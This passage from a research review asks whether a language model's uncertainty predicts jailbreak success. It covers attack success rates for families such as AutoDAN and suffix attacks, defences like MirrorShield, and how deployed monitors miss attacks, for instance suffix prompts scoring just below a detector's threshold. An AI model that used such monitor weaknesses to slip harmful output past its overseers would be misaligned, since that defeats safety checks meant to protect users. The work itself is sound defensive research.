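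### System prompts and sampling settings

Developers usually surround a user's message with a system prompt and a chat template, the fixed markers that show whose turn it is. The model reads both, so they can change the distribution over replies. Chen and colleagues tested four short instructions, putting each in front of the prompts. All four raised the first-token AUROC for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, from 0.89 to between 0.92 and 0.96. For Cipher, three of the four lowered it slightly.

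Instructions to the model also change how often attacks succeed. In Pu and colleagues' comparison of defences, a reminder to behave responsibly reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 31.5% to 12.5% on Llama 2 and from 73.4% to 46.1% on Vicuna. If an experiment used a system prompt for harmless requests but not for attacks, the system prompt alone could therefore create or remove a difference in entropy between them. Using the same template and system prompt for every request removes this confound, although the result may hold only for that setup.

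Sampling settings are easier to overlook. Many programs sample only from the k most probable tokens at each step. Keeping the top 40 tokens and rescaling their probabilities lowers the entropy of the distribution described earlier, with one token at 0.5 and 500 others at 0.001 each, from about 5.5 bits to about 0.76. The settings also limit which replies can appear, which affects whether the model gives a harmful one.

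Nguyen and colleagues sampled from Llama 2 and Vicuna at a temperature of 0.8, using only the 40 most likely tokens, and from Qwen3 at 0.6, using the top 20. They warn that because of such differences, they can't explain why Vicuna was the most vulnerable. A study of uncertainty should sample every reply with the same settings and compute entropy from the full distribution, before removing any tokens.

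### The judge of success

A judge's errors can create a correlation between the model's uncertainty and measured jailbreak success. Santilli and colleagues distinguish errors that are independent of the uncertainty score, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5, from errors that vary with the score, which can push it in either direction. Counting garbled replies as harmful is an error that varies with the score.

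Choosing a stricter judge doesn't solve this. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier counted more translated requests as successful than the language model did, but it counted none of the 150 cases of a fiction-based attack, while the language model counted 56. The two judges differ in which kinds of reply they count as successful, so changing the judge could change which attack families appear to combine uncertainty with success.

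The number of replies an attack is allowed also affects its success rate. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, while the fiction-based attack succeeded 32% of the time with one. When each was allowed up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fiction-based attack 66%. If one of these attacks produced higher entropy than the other, the sign of the correlation between entropy and success would depend on these limits.

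Researchers can limit these problems by allowing every attack the same number of replies, having several judges score the same saved replies, and having people check a sample of them without seeing the uncertainty scores. The human check is essential. When Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### Attacks that researchers already know to work

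Researchers often collect jailbreak prompts that have worked before, which leaves few failures for comparison, as in Rubenbauer and colleagues' experiments. This selection can also change the measured uncertainty, because heavily optimised attacks may produce unusually low uncertainty at the first token.

The D-REX results show that the choice of prompts can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Krishna and colleagues tested each model on prompts that people had written while attacking that model, and on a random sample of 500 prompts from the whole competition. The success rates for Amazon's Nova Pro were 28.22% on the first set and 0.20% on the second, where only one prompt worked. The rates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 39.72% and 42.05%, so Nova Pro looks somewhat similar to Gemini on the first set but nearly immune on the second.

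Even the tailored prompts failed more often than they succeeded, although participants had to submit attacks that had worked. Strict scoring may explain part of the drop, since the researchers used the lowest score from four judges. Another likely cause is regression to the mean. If a prompt works 30% of the time and a participant submits it after a lucky try, it will usually fail when retested.

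The same thing happens in reverse when researchers select requests that a model refused. Kim and colleagues, for example, kept only requests that several models had refused without a long context. Some of those refusals could have been due to chance, and a few requests would succeed on a second try no matter what the researchers added.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a check for this. It uses how often the model had refused each original request to estimate how many of the 265 rewritten versions the model would always answer if rewriting made no difference. The estimate was about 29 (95% range 20 to 39), far below the observed 263. An uncertainty study could use the same calculation, or avoid the problem by fixing its list of prompts in advance, keeping the failures and sampling new replies for the analysis.

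### Matched prompts and MirrorShield

Matching controls for several confounds at once by comparing each suspect prompt with one that shares its main features. Pu and colleagues' MirrorShield defence uses matching. For each incoming prompt, a language model writes harmless "mirrors" with a similar number of tokens, similar grammar and a neutral or positive tone. GPT-4o checks the candidates and keeps up to five that meet all three conditions.

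The defence then compares attention entropy. As a model reads a prompt, it gives each token a set of attention weights, which determine how much the token's internal representation draws on each of the other tokens. The weights add up to 1, so they have an entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over the attention heads, the parts of the network that compute these weights. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of tokens, or about 3.9 nats for 50 tokens and 6.2 for 500. Attention entropy therefore depends directly on length, and an unmatched comparison would be hard to interpret.

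MirrorShield uses two mirrors, m₁ and m₂, to judge whether the prompt x is unusual:

RIU = |H(m₁) − H(m₂)| / |H(x) − H(m₁)|.

If the mirrors differ by 0.10 and the prompt differs from the first mirror by 0.11, the ratio is 0.91 and the prompt looks ordinary. If the prompt instead differs by 0.40, the ratio is 0.25 and the program flags it. Flagged prompts go through simplification and further questions before the model answers.

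The best threshold for Llama 2 was 0.80, which gave 97% accuracy on 100 harmless prompts and 100 attacks. The full defence reduced the average success rate of the ten attacks from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. The quality of answers to harmless requests hardly changed.

Pu and colleagues also removed the matching conditions one at a time. Without matched grammar, one attack's success rate on Vicuna rose from 2.8% to 43.7%. Without matched length, every success rate they list returned to its undefended value. This result doesn't show how strongly length confounds other measures, because the calculation compares the two prompts token by token and works only if they have the same number of tokens.

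The reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best threshold using the same 200 prompts they tested it on. At a threshold of 0.90, accuracy was only 75%. The matching is also incomplete, because a mirror copies the grammar of a prompt but not its meaning or the rarity of its words. Topic and vocabulary could therefore still explain the difference. A positive tone doesn't guarantee that a prompt is harmless either, since someone can ask politely for something dangerous.

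The score is based on attention entropy, which doesn't directly measure uncertainty about the reply. Attention can be spread widely over a prompt even when the next token is obvious. The formula also uses absolute differences, so it flags a prompt with unusually low attention entropy as readily as one with unusually high entropy. The 97% accuracy is evidence that attacks produce different attention patterns from similarly built harmless prompts, but not that they make the model more uncertain.

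To test whether uncertainty predicts an attack's success, successful attacks should be compared with failed ones that have the same wrapper, a similar length and perplexity, and the same type of request. Comparing attacks with matched harmless prompts can only show whether a prompt looks like an attack. Luo and colleagues' experiment with wrapped requests includes both successes and failures, so adding entropy scores to its records would allow a small test of this kind without new attacks.

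## How to test whether uncertainty predicts jailbreak success

Adding entropy scores to Luo and colleagues' records would be an easy first step, but those records contain only 27 harmful replies. With 27 successes and 73 failures, an AUROC of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.78, so the predictor could be nearly useless or fairly good. A convincing study needs many more attempts, spread over different requests, kinds of attack and models.

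### The prompts

A researcher takes 100 harmful requests from public benchmarks and combines each with 20 published attack families, which gives 2,000 attack prompts. Adding the 100 plain requests brings the total to 2,100. The researcher also pairs each prompt with a harmless request of the same type in the same wrapper, to measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the wrapper. Every model receives the same prompts with the same system prompt and sampling settings. The researcher fixes the list of prompts before seeing any results and keeps the attacks that fail.

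Because every request appears in every family, the researcher can distinguish a request that models answer easily from an attack that works well. The public benchmark HarmBench already contains such prompts. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 of them, which combine 300 requests with 91 attack templates, and found that a prompt's chance of success depends on the particular pairing as well as on the strength of the attack and the difficulty of the request. Prompt success correlated more strongly between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs on the same data, with a difference of 0.210 between the two correlations. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the difference grew to 0.525.

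### Separate replies for uncertainty and success

Measuring uncertainty and attack success on the same replies can make uncertainty look like a perfect predictor when it predicts nothing. Suppose the model has a 0.05 probability of complying with each prompt, and the researcher samples ten replies per prompt. About 60% of prompts get ten refusals, so their decision entropy is 0 and the attack counts as a failure. The rest get at least one harmful answer, so their entropy is above 0 and the attack counts as a success. Entropy then separates successes from failures with an AUROC of almost exactly 1.0, even though every prompt is equally likely to succeed. If the researcher measured success on new replies, the AUROC would be about 0.5.

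The researcher can avoid this in two ways. One is to measure uncertainty before the model replies, using the first-token probabilities or the entropy trend in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. The other, for semantic entropy and other measures that need replies, is to measure uncertainty on ten replies and jailbreak success on another ten. Chang and colleagues similarly used half of each model's replies to choose the prompts that broke it most often and the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts, so that chance failures in the first half would not inflate the measured rate.

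Scores based on ten replies are noisy, which weakens the correlation. Chang and colleagues corrected for noise with a formula from 1904:

corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, estimated by comparing one half of the replies with the other. If uncertainty has a reliability of 0.6 and success has one of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43. The corrected value is the better estimate of the underlying link. For a developer who would have only the noisy score, the uncorrected value is the relevant one.

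### Checking the judge

An automated judge has to label tens of thousands of replies, so people need to check a sample of its labels. Chang and colleagues calculated an average failure rate of 0.528 from their judge's labels, but 0.278 after correcting for errors found in an audit.

For a separate check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model had written them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

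κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each call half of the replies refusals, they would agree on 50% of the replies by chance, and a kappa of 0.65 means they agreed on 82.5%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, compares people with automated judges using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge's overall success rate can match that of human raters even when its decisions on individual replies differ from theirs. They also recommend checking whether irrelevant changes, such as formatting, affect its decisions. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) had this problem with a judge that searched for refusal phrases. The judge matched straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so at least 80 of the 472 replies it counted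 as successes were refusals, 49 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. That model appeared far more vulnerable than Llama 3 8B (40.8% against 16.8%), but the difference almost disappeared with a judge that assessed the content (18.4% against 17.2%).

The people checking the judge should label equal numbers of replies to prompts with low, medium and high uncertainty. The researcher can then use their labels to correct for the judge's errors that vary with uncertainty.

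### How many replies and how many prompts

The 95% margin of error for a compliance probability π estimated from n replies is about 1.96 · √(π(1 − π)/n). It is largest when π is 0.5. Setting it to 0.1 gives

n = 1.96² · 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96.

Sampling 96 replies is enough to estimate any compliance probability to within about 0.1, while with ten replies the margin can reach about 0.31. Even 96 replies are too few to measure rare failures. If the model refuses all 96 times, its compliance probability could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 refusals in a row.

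Sampling 96 replies to every prompt would be a poor use of a budget, because replies to the same prompt tell the researcher little about other prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this trade-off for an average over T replies, with M replies per prompt:

variance = (M · V_between + V_within) / T.

V_between is the variance between prompts and V_within is the variance between replies to the same prompt. For a fixed total number of replies, T, the variance of the estimate is lowest when each prompt gets one reply (M = 1). Suppose V_between is 0.08, V_within is 0.12 and the budget is 9,600 replies. One reply to each of 9,600 prompts gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, while 96 replies to each of 100 prompts give 2.9 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*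 (2026) gives similar advice based on data from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in its estimates, so adding new questions helped more than repeating the same ones.

The formula applies to an average success rate and assumes that new prompts are independent and take no effort to add. Estimating how success depends on semantic entropy also requires a decent measurement of entropy for each prompt. A reasonable compromise is to collect ten replies for uncertainty and ten for success on each of the 2,100 harmful prompts, and ten for uncertainty on each harmless partner. A random 200 of the harmful prompts then get 86 more replies each, for a total of 96 measuring success, to check the shape of the relationship between entropy and success. The total is about 80,000 replies per model. Chang and colleagues collected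 about 64,000 per model for their jailbreak prompts alone, on 150 models.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, suggests a more efficient way to distribute the extra replies. After a pilot, each question gets further replies in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. A prompt with a compliance probability of 0.5 would get about five times as many as one with 0.01. Jailbreak tests also need a minimum number of extra replies for every prompt. If all the pilot replies are refusals, the estimated standard deviation is 0 and the prompt would otherwise get none, although it might still succeed once in 50 tries.

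The number of attack families matters as much as the number of prompts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the cost of reusing templates with school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, but with ten problems from each of ten templates it was 9.2 points. The textbook formula says that m problems per template multiply the variance by

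1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. If ρ were only 0.1 for prompts in the same attack family, 2,000 prompts in 20 families would estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 183 independent prompts. Ignoring such groups makes results look too certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors that were more than three times as large once the calculation allowed for related questions.

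### A mixed logistic model

The data are nested, because several replies belong to each prompt and each prompt belongs to a request and an attack family. The whole structure repeats for every model. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that most evaluation data have a structure like this, but few analyses allow for it. A mixed logistic model does. Let π be the probability that language model m complies with prompt p, and let u be the uncertainty. The equation is

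log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β_W(u − ū) + β_B ū + γ₁ log L + γ₂ log PPL + r + f + g + e.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. On the right, ū is the language model's average uncertainty over all the harmful prompts, L is the prompt's length in tokens and PPL is its perplexity. The last four terms are random effects for the request (r), the attack family (f), the language model (g) and the combination of prompt and language model (e). The random effect for the request, for example, gives each request its own level of difficulty but assumes that the levels follow a bell curve, which pulls the estimates for poorly measured requests towards the average.

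The equation splits uncertainty into two parts. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend this split for grouped data because a variable can relate to the outcome differently within groups than between them.

β_W answers the success question. It compares prompts on the same language model and shows whether those with unusually high uncertainty for that model succeed more often, after allowing for length, perplexity, request and family. If u is in standard deviations and β_W is 0.7, one standard deviation more uncertainty doubles the odds of compliance. A probability of 10% becomes 18%, and one of 50% becomes 67%.

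β_B answers the question about whole models, because it shows whether those with higher average uncertainty comply more often. Neither coefficient answers the detection question, since the equation covers only harmful prompts. For that, the researcher calculates the AUROC between the attack prompts and their harmless partners.

A linear term for uncertainty may be too simple. If uncertainty peaks at intermediate compliance probabilities, as decision entropy does, β_W could be close to 0 despite a strong relationship. Adding the square of (u − ū) might not reveal this relationship, because low uncertainty would occur at both very low and very high compliance. Plotting uncertainty against compliance for the 200 prompts with 96 replies each would show it. Length and perplexity need squared terms, because their effects can change direction.

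The equation also assumes that β_W is the same for every attack family and language model, which earlier results on Vicuna and Llama 2 make unlikely. Letting the coefficient vary can change the conclusion. Bell and colleagues describe a reanalysis of a study that linked high public debt to low economic growth. Letting the effect differ between countries left the estimate at −0.021 but tripled its standard error, from 0.003 to 0.009. In another reanalysis, an apparent effect of democracy on tariffs was due to a single country, Bangladesh. Similarly, one unusual attack family could make uncertainty appear to predict jailbreak success.

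Families can also differ from each other in both uncertainty and success, and the random effect f does not fully separate these differences from those within a family. The researcher should therefore also subtract each family's average uncertainty on each model and enter that average as a separate term. Bell and colleagues note that these splits aren't exact when the outcome is yes or no, though the error was rarely serious in simulations.

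### How pooling can reverse the result

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each receive 200 attack prompts, with one reply per prompt.

| Model | Uncertainty | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 bits | 100 | 60 |
| A | 0.4 bits | 100 | 80 |
| B | 0.6 bits | 100 | 10 |
| B | 0.8 bits | 100 | 30 |

Within each model, the more uncertain prompts succeed 20 percentage points more often, and the AUROC for predicting success is 0.62 on model A and 0.66 on model B. If a researcher pools the data from both models, higher uncertainty appears to predict failure instead. In the pooled data, 70% of attempts succeed below 0.5 bits and only 20% succeed above it, and the AUROC drops to 0.30.

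Fitting a straight line to the success rates gives a slope of +1.0 per bit within each model and −1.25 between the two models' averages. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two. Most of the variation in uncertainty here is between models, so the between-model slope gets 80% of the weight, and the pooled slope is −0.8. Model B might be a well-trained model that refuses in varied language, and model A a poorly trained one with predictable answers. Real models can differ this much in their usual entropy, as Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 did in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

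A reversal like this is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that it is most likely when people draw conclusions about one level from data on another, such as conclusions about individuals from data on whole populations. Bell and colleagues give an example from American politics, where richer states tend to elect Democrats but richer voters within a state tend to support Republicans. *To center or not to center?* (Hamaker and Grasman, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which a person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but people who type fast on average make fewer because they have more practice.

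### What would count as success

A positive β_W would not show that uncertainty is useful, because information that is easier to get might predict success just as well. The researcher should compare two predictors, one using prompt length, perplexity and the score of a harmfulness classifier that reads only the prompt, and one that adds uncertainty to these three. A classifier that reads the reply would be too similar to the judge. The fit should also allow a high harmfulness score to predict failure, since Luo and colleagues' successful attacks tended to score as less harmful.

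The test must use attack families that were not used in fitting, because probes for jailbreak success have often failed on new attacks. The researcher fits both predictors on 19 families, predicts success on the remaining one and repeats this for each of the 20. The test requests should also be new. Qiu first separated mathematics templates by difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions in the pilot data also appeared in the test data at another level. Correcting this barely changed the results for single attempts, but for the best of 16 attempts it lowered the estimated correlation between problems from the same template from 0.42 to 0.28.

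A researcher could require that adding uncertainty as a predictor raise the average AUROC by at least 0.03, with a 95% interval entirely above 0. The 0.03 threshold is a judgment call, but the researcher should choose it before seeing the data. An interval entirely below 0.03 would count as a negative result, and a wide interval that includes both 0 and 0.03 would mean that the study was too small. Chang and colleagues likewise fixed each prediction, and the rule for interpreting it, before running their experiment.

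The researcher should also name one main uncertainty measure in advance. If someone tests eight independent measures, none of which actually predicts jailbreak success, there is a 34% chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test.

The researcher can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole attack families, but this works badly with few groups. In Qiu's tests on mathematics problems, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. Twenty families is therefore close to the minimum.

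### Changing uncertainty while keeping the meaning fixed

Even if uncertainty predicts whether new attacks succeed, it may be a by-product of jailbreaks rather than a cause. Researchers have designed attacks to raise a model's entropy, but rewriting a prompt changes more than the model's uncertainty. A causal test has to change uncertainty while keeping the request the same.

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, since it affects neither the prompt nor the model's parameters. Suppose the reply depends on one choice between refusing, with a probability of 0.95, and complying, with a probability of 0.05. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of compliance to 19%. If the prompt instead succeeds 95% of the time, the same change lowers its success rate to 81%. Flatter probabilities alone would therefore raise compliance among mostly refused prompts. A rise among prompts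 that already worked more than half the time would be more interesting, because flattening would lower compliance there.

Another test compares paraphrases of the same prompt. The researcher prepares several versions of each prompt with similar length and perplexity, and people confirm that they mean the same thing. The researcher measures uncertainty on one set of replies, then uses a new set to compare how often the jailbreak succeeds for the versions with the highest and lowest uncertainty. Because the versions still differ in wording, this is weaker evidence of causation than an intervention that keeps the prompt's wording the same.

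Researchers can also change the model's internal state without changing the text or the sampling. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) start with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that works. They copy selected features of the internal state from the plain version to the jailbreak until the model refuses again. On a Llama chat model, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20.

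Kumar and Ahuja did not study uncertainty, but a researcher could measure entropy before and after their changes. The first token would be a bad place to measure it, because their method chooses changes that bring the first-token probabilities closer to those for the refused request, and this would also move the entropy towards that of a refusal. A fairer test would choose changes that alter entropy without using refusals as a target, and count how often the model refuses. Kumar and Ahuja also argue that different attacks may work through different internal features, so the researcher should report the effect for each attack family as well as the average.

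| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher uncertainty raises compliance, even for prompts that already work most of the time | Uncertainty, or something that changes with it, weakens refusal |
| Higher uncertainty moves compliance towards 50% from both sides | The outcome becomes more random, with no specific effect on refusal |
| Higher uncertainty doesn't change compliance | Uncertainty is probably not a cause, though it may still predict success |
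| Restoring refusal lowers uncertainty, but lowering uncertainty doesn't restore refusal | Low uncertainty is a result of refusing |

### Comparing whole models

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) showed that we can predict which models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. They sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, ran the replies through an encoder and averaged each model's results for each prompt. They treated two models as close if these averages were similar, and estimated a new model's attack success rate from the rates of models close to it.

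They combined this estimate with a direct count of successful attacks on the new model and tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. With 50 prompts, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Most of that performance came from the direct count. Adding the information about similar models reduced the average error in the estimated success rate by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Replies to harmless prompts were about as informative as replies to a typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that the method detects a model's general way of responding.

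Helm and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, and their method discards most of the information about it by averaging each model's replies to a prompt. Two models can have the same average reply even if one always writes nearly the same thing and the other varies a great deal. Helm and colleagues mention richer summaries of the replies as future work. Researchers could test whether the spread of replies improves the prediction by adding semantic dispersion to the averages. The second experiment in the study would suit this test well, because attack success ranged from 22% to 80% across 100 system prompts. All the prompts were used with a single model, Gemma 3 4B, so differences in training or in how models split text into tokens couldn't affect the comparison.

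Niloy and Rahaman compared seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 250 prompts and one reply per prompt. They did not measure output uncertainty. Their "perplexity filter" scores features such as special characters and non-Latin letters, not token probabilities. The rank correlation between model size and attack success was −0.64, with a p-value of 0.12. They concluded that size doesn't predict robustness.

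Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.22, so size could be a very strong predictor or have no effect. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The same threshold would apply to a rank correlation with the models' average entropy.

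A study needs about 29 independent models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 four times out of five, and about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for standard methods of handling grouped data. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. With fewer than 11 models, the researcher should give each model its own fixed intercept in the equation. This removes β_B but leaves β_W, so the researcher can still answer the success question.

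Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so they are not independent. If the correlation between models from the same provider were 0.5, Helm and colleagues' 82 models would provide only about as much evidence as 37 independent ones. Models trained on the same data can also differ considerably. When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of data sets using one model trained on each, 23.4% of the rankings were the reverse of those based on the average of six models per data set. A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its data set by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the data sets differed from one another.

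Their 150 models are nevertheless well suited to estimating β_B. They have the same architecture and received the same kind of safety training. Chang and colleagues released the weights and the judge's labels for each prompt, so a researcher would only need to sample new replies and measure their entropy. The models come from 25 data sets, with three pretraining runs on each, so the analysis could separate a link between entropy and jailbreak success across data sets from one across runs on the same data. Each model has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have, so a link found in these models might not hold for larger ones.

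## Using uncertainty to monitor a deployed system

An uncertainty score could predict jailbreak success in a controlled study and still be of little use in a deployed system. A monitor has to classify each request while a user waits, and almost all requests are harmless. Detectors with a high AUROC have missed most attacks when researchers kept false alarms rare, and nobody seems to have tested uncertainty scores this way.

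### Where a monitor can measure uncertainty

A monitor can measure uncertainty at several points in a single request. The delays in the table assume a 250-token reply generated at 48 tokens per second, about the speed Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured in *TERM* for Llama 3.1 8B without a defence.

| Point of measurement | Example | Delay before the user sees text | Extra text to generate |
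|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Entropy trend inside the network | Almost none | None |
| First token | First-token confidence | Almost none | None |
| First ten tokens | SENTRY | 0.2 seconds | Up to ten tokens |
| Whole reply | Token-level entropy | 5 seconds | None |
| Ten replies | Semantic entropy | 5 seconds if they run in parallel | Nine more replies |

SENTRY computes its score from a reply generated by always picking the most probable next token, so a chatbot that samples its replies at random has to generate extra text. Some other detectors need a separate pass over the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' timing test, a perplexity filter added 18 seconds to a batch that otherwise took 394 seconds. GradSafe, which computes gradients (how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt), added 11 seconds.

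Measurements taken early in a reply take little compute, but they are less informative about the outcome, since a model can open with an agreeable phrase and then refuse. A monitor that scores the whole reply can still let the user read it as the model writes, updating the score along the way. It can also stop the reply partway, though the user will already have read some of it.

The developer of a model can use any of these measures. A company that uses the model through a provider's API can't see hidden states, and it gets token probabilities only if the provider returns them. Chen and colleagues could test ChatGPT 3.5 because its API returned the probabilities of generated tokens. A company that gets only text can use only semantic dispersion or the discrete version of semantic entropy, both of which require several replies. If the provider does return probabilities, attackers could use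 them to estimate how close a prompt came to the threshold.

### What a flag can trigger

Refusing a flagged request takes the fewest resources, but every false alarm leaves a user without an answer. Logging the request for review doesn't inconvenience anyone and lets a reviewer close an attacker's account, but only after the harmful reply has gone out.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes responses between these two for a model with advanced hacking abilities. One monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action before continuing. In the API, the task stops. The model also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

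Replacing a reply with a new sample when uncertainty is high gains nothing, because the new reply has the same chance of complying as the first. The monitor could instead draw four replies and refuse if any of them is a refusal. With a compliance probability of 0.5, all four would comply only 6% of the time. With a probability of 0.95, all four would comply 81% of the time, so the rule does little against the most reliable attacks. It also increases wrong refusals of harmless requests. A question that the model wrongly refuses 5% of the time would be refused 19% of the time.

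The monitor can also send a flagged request to a slower and more accurate classifier. A false alarm then does much less harm, because the user usually still gets an answer.

### False alarms on real user traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how many attacks detectors catch when a developer limits false alarms. They used four chat models, twelve attack families and five detectors. Four of the detectors work with the model's internals:

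- MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's hidden states with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect scores refusal-related patterns in the hidden states.
- A linear probe learns to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

The fifth detector measures perplexity over short stretches of the prompt.

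The researchers set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%. SENTRY's threshold, set on 50 harmless prompts, had a similar weakness.

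Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to roughly 5% but lowered detection. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The table shows the Llama 2 results with thresholds set on real prompts.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Attacks caught, 1% target | Attacks caught, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
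| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

Perplexity caught more attacks than MTK at the 1% target, although its AUROC was barely better than guessing. It caught every prompt from one family of suffix attacks and few from most other families. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too many harmless requests to be practical. Across all four models, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at the 1% target.

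Two attack families with similar AUROCs can also have very different detection rates. For MTK on Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.97 for AutoDAN and 0.94 for the suffix attack, but at a 5% false-alarm target MTK caught 94% of the AutoDAN prompts and only 11% of the suffix prompts. The suffix prompts had almost identical scores, most just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of them.

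Neither the four internal detectors nor the perplexity of the prompt measures the model's uncertainty about its reply. There seems to be no equivalent test of first-token confidence, TokenSAR or semantic entropy on real traffic. The results therefore don't show that uncertainty would fail, but they do show that a detector with a high AUROC won't necessarily catch most attacks. Chen's full method had an AUROC of 0.96 for AutoDAN on Llama 2, which is between the two values for MTK, and a developer can't tell from that number alone whether the method would catch most of the attacks or few of them.

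Many uncertainty scores don't need stored examples of attacks, which may be an advantage. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling the suffix attack. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell even for the suffix attack, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who updates a detector's stored examples after each new attack could weaken it against older attacks without noticing.

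### One attack in a thousand requests

Suppose a system receives a million requests, and one in a thousand is an attack. A monitor that catches 57% of attacks, as MTK did on Llama 2, flags 570 of the 1,000 attacks. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The share of flags that are correct is

precision = r · TPR / (r · TPR + (1 − r) · FPR),

where r is the share of requests that are attacks, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. Here it is 570/50,520, or 1.1%. If a person spent one minute on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

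The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the attack rate, which is an assumption. If one request in a hundred were an attack, about 10% of the flags would be correct. At one in a thousand, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.057% for half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. This is far below SENTRY's 25% and well below the strictest target that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

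### A cheap first stage and a better second stage

A two-stage monitor can tolerate many more false alarms in its first stage than a single-stage monitor can. Suppose the second stage is a classifier that catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. The table uses the same million requests. The strict first stage catches 57% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the loose one catches 95% at a 20% false-alarm rate.

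| Monitor | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags | Requests the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict first stage alone | 570 | 49,950 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 1,000,000 |
| Strict first stage, then classifier | 513 | 500 | 51% | 50,520 |
| Loose first stage, then classifier | 855 | 1,998 | 30% | 200,750 |

The strict version saves the most computation, but 430 attacks never reach the classifier. The loose version misses only 50 attacks at the first stage, and the classifier still checks only a fifth of the traffic. These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors. In practice, the harmless requests that the first stage sends to the classifier are probably the ones that look most like attacks, so the classifier would wrongly flag more than 1% of them.

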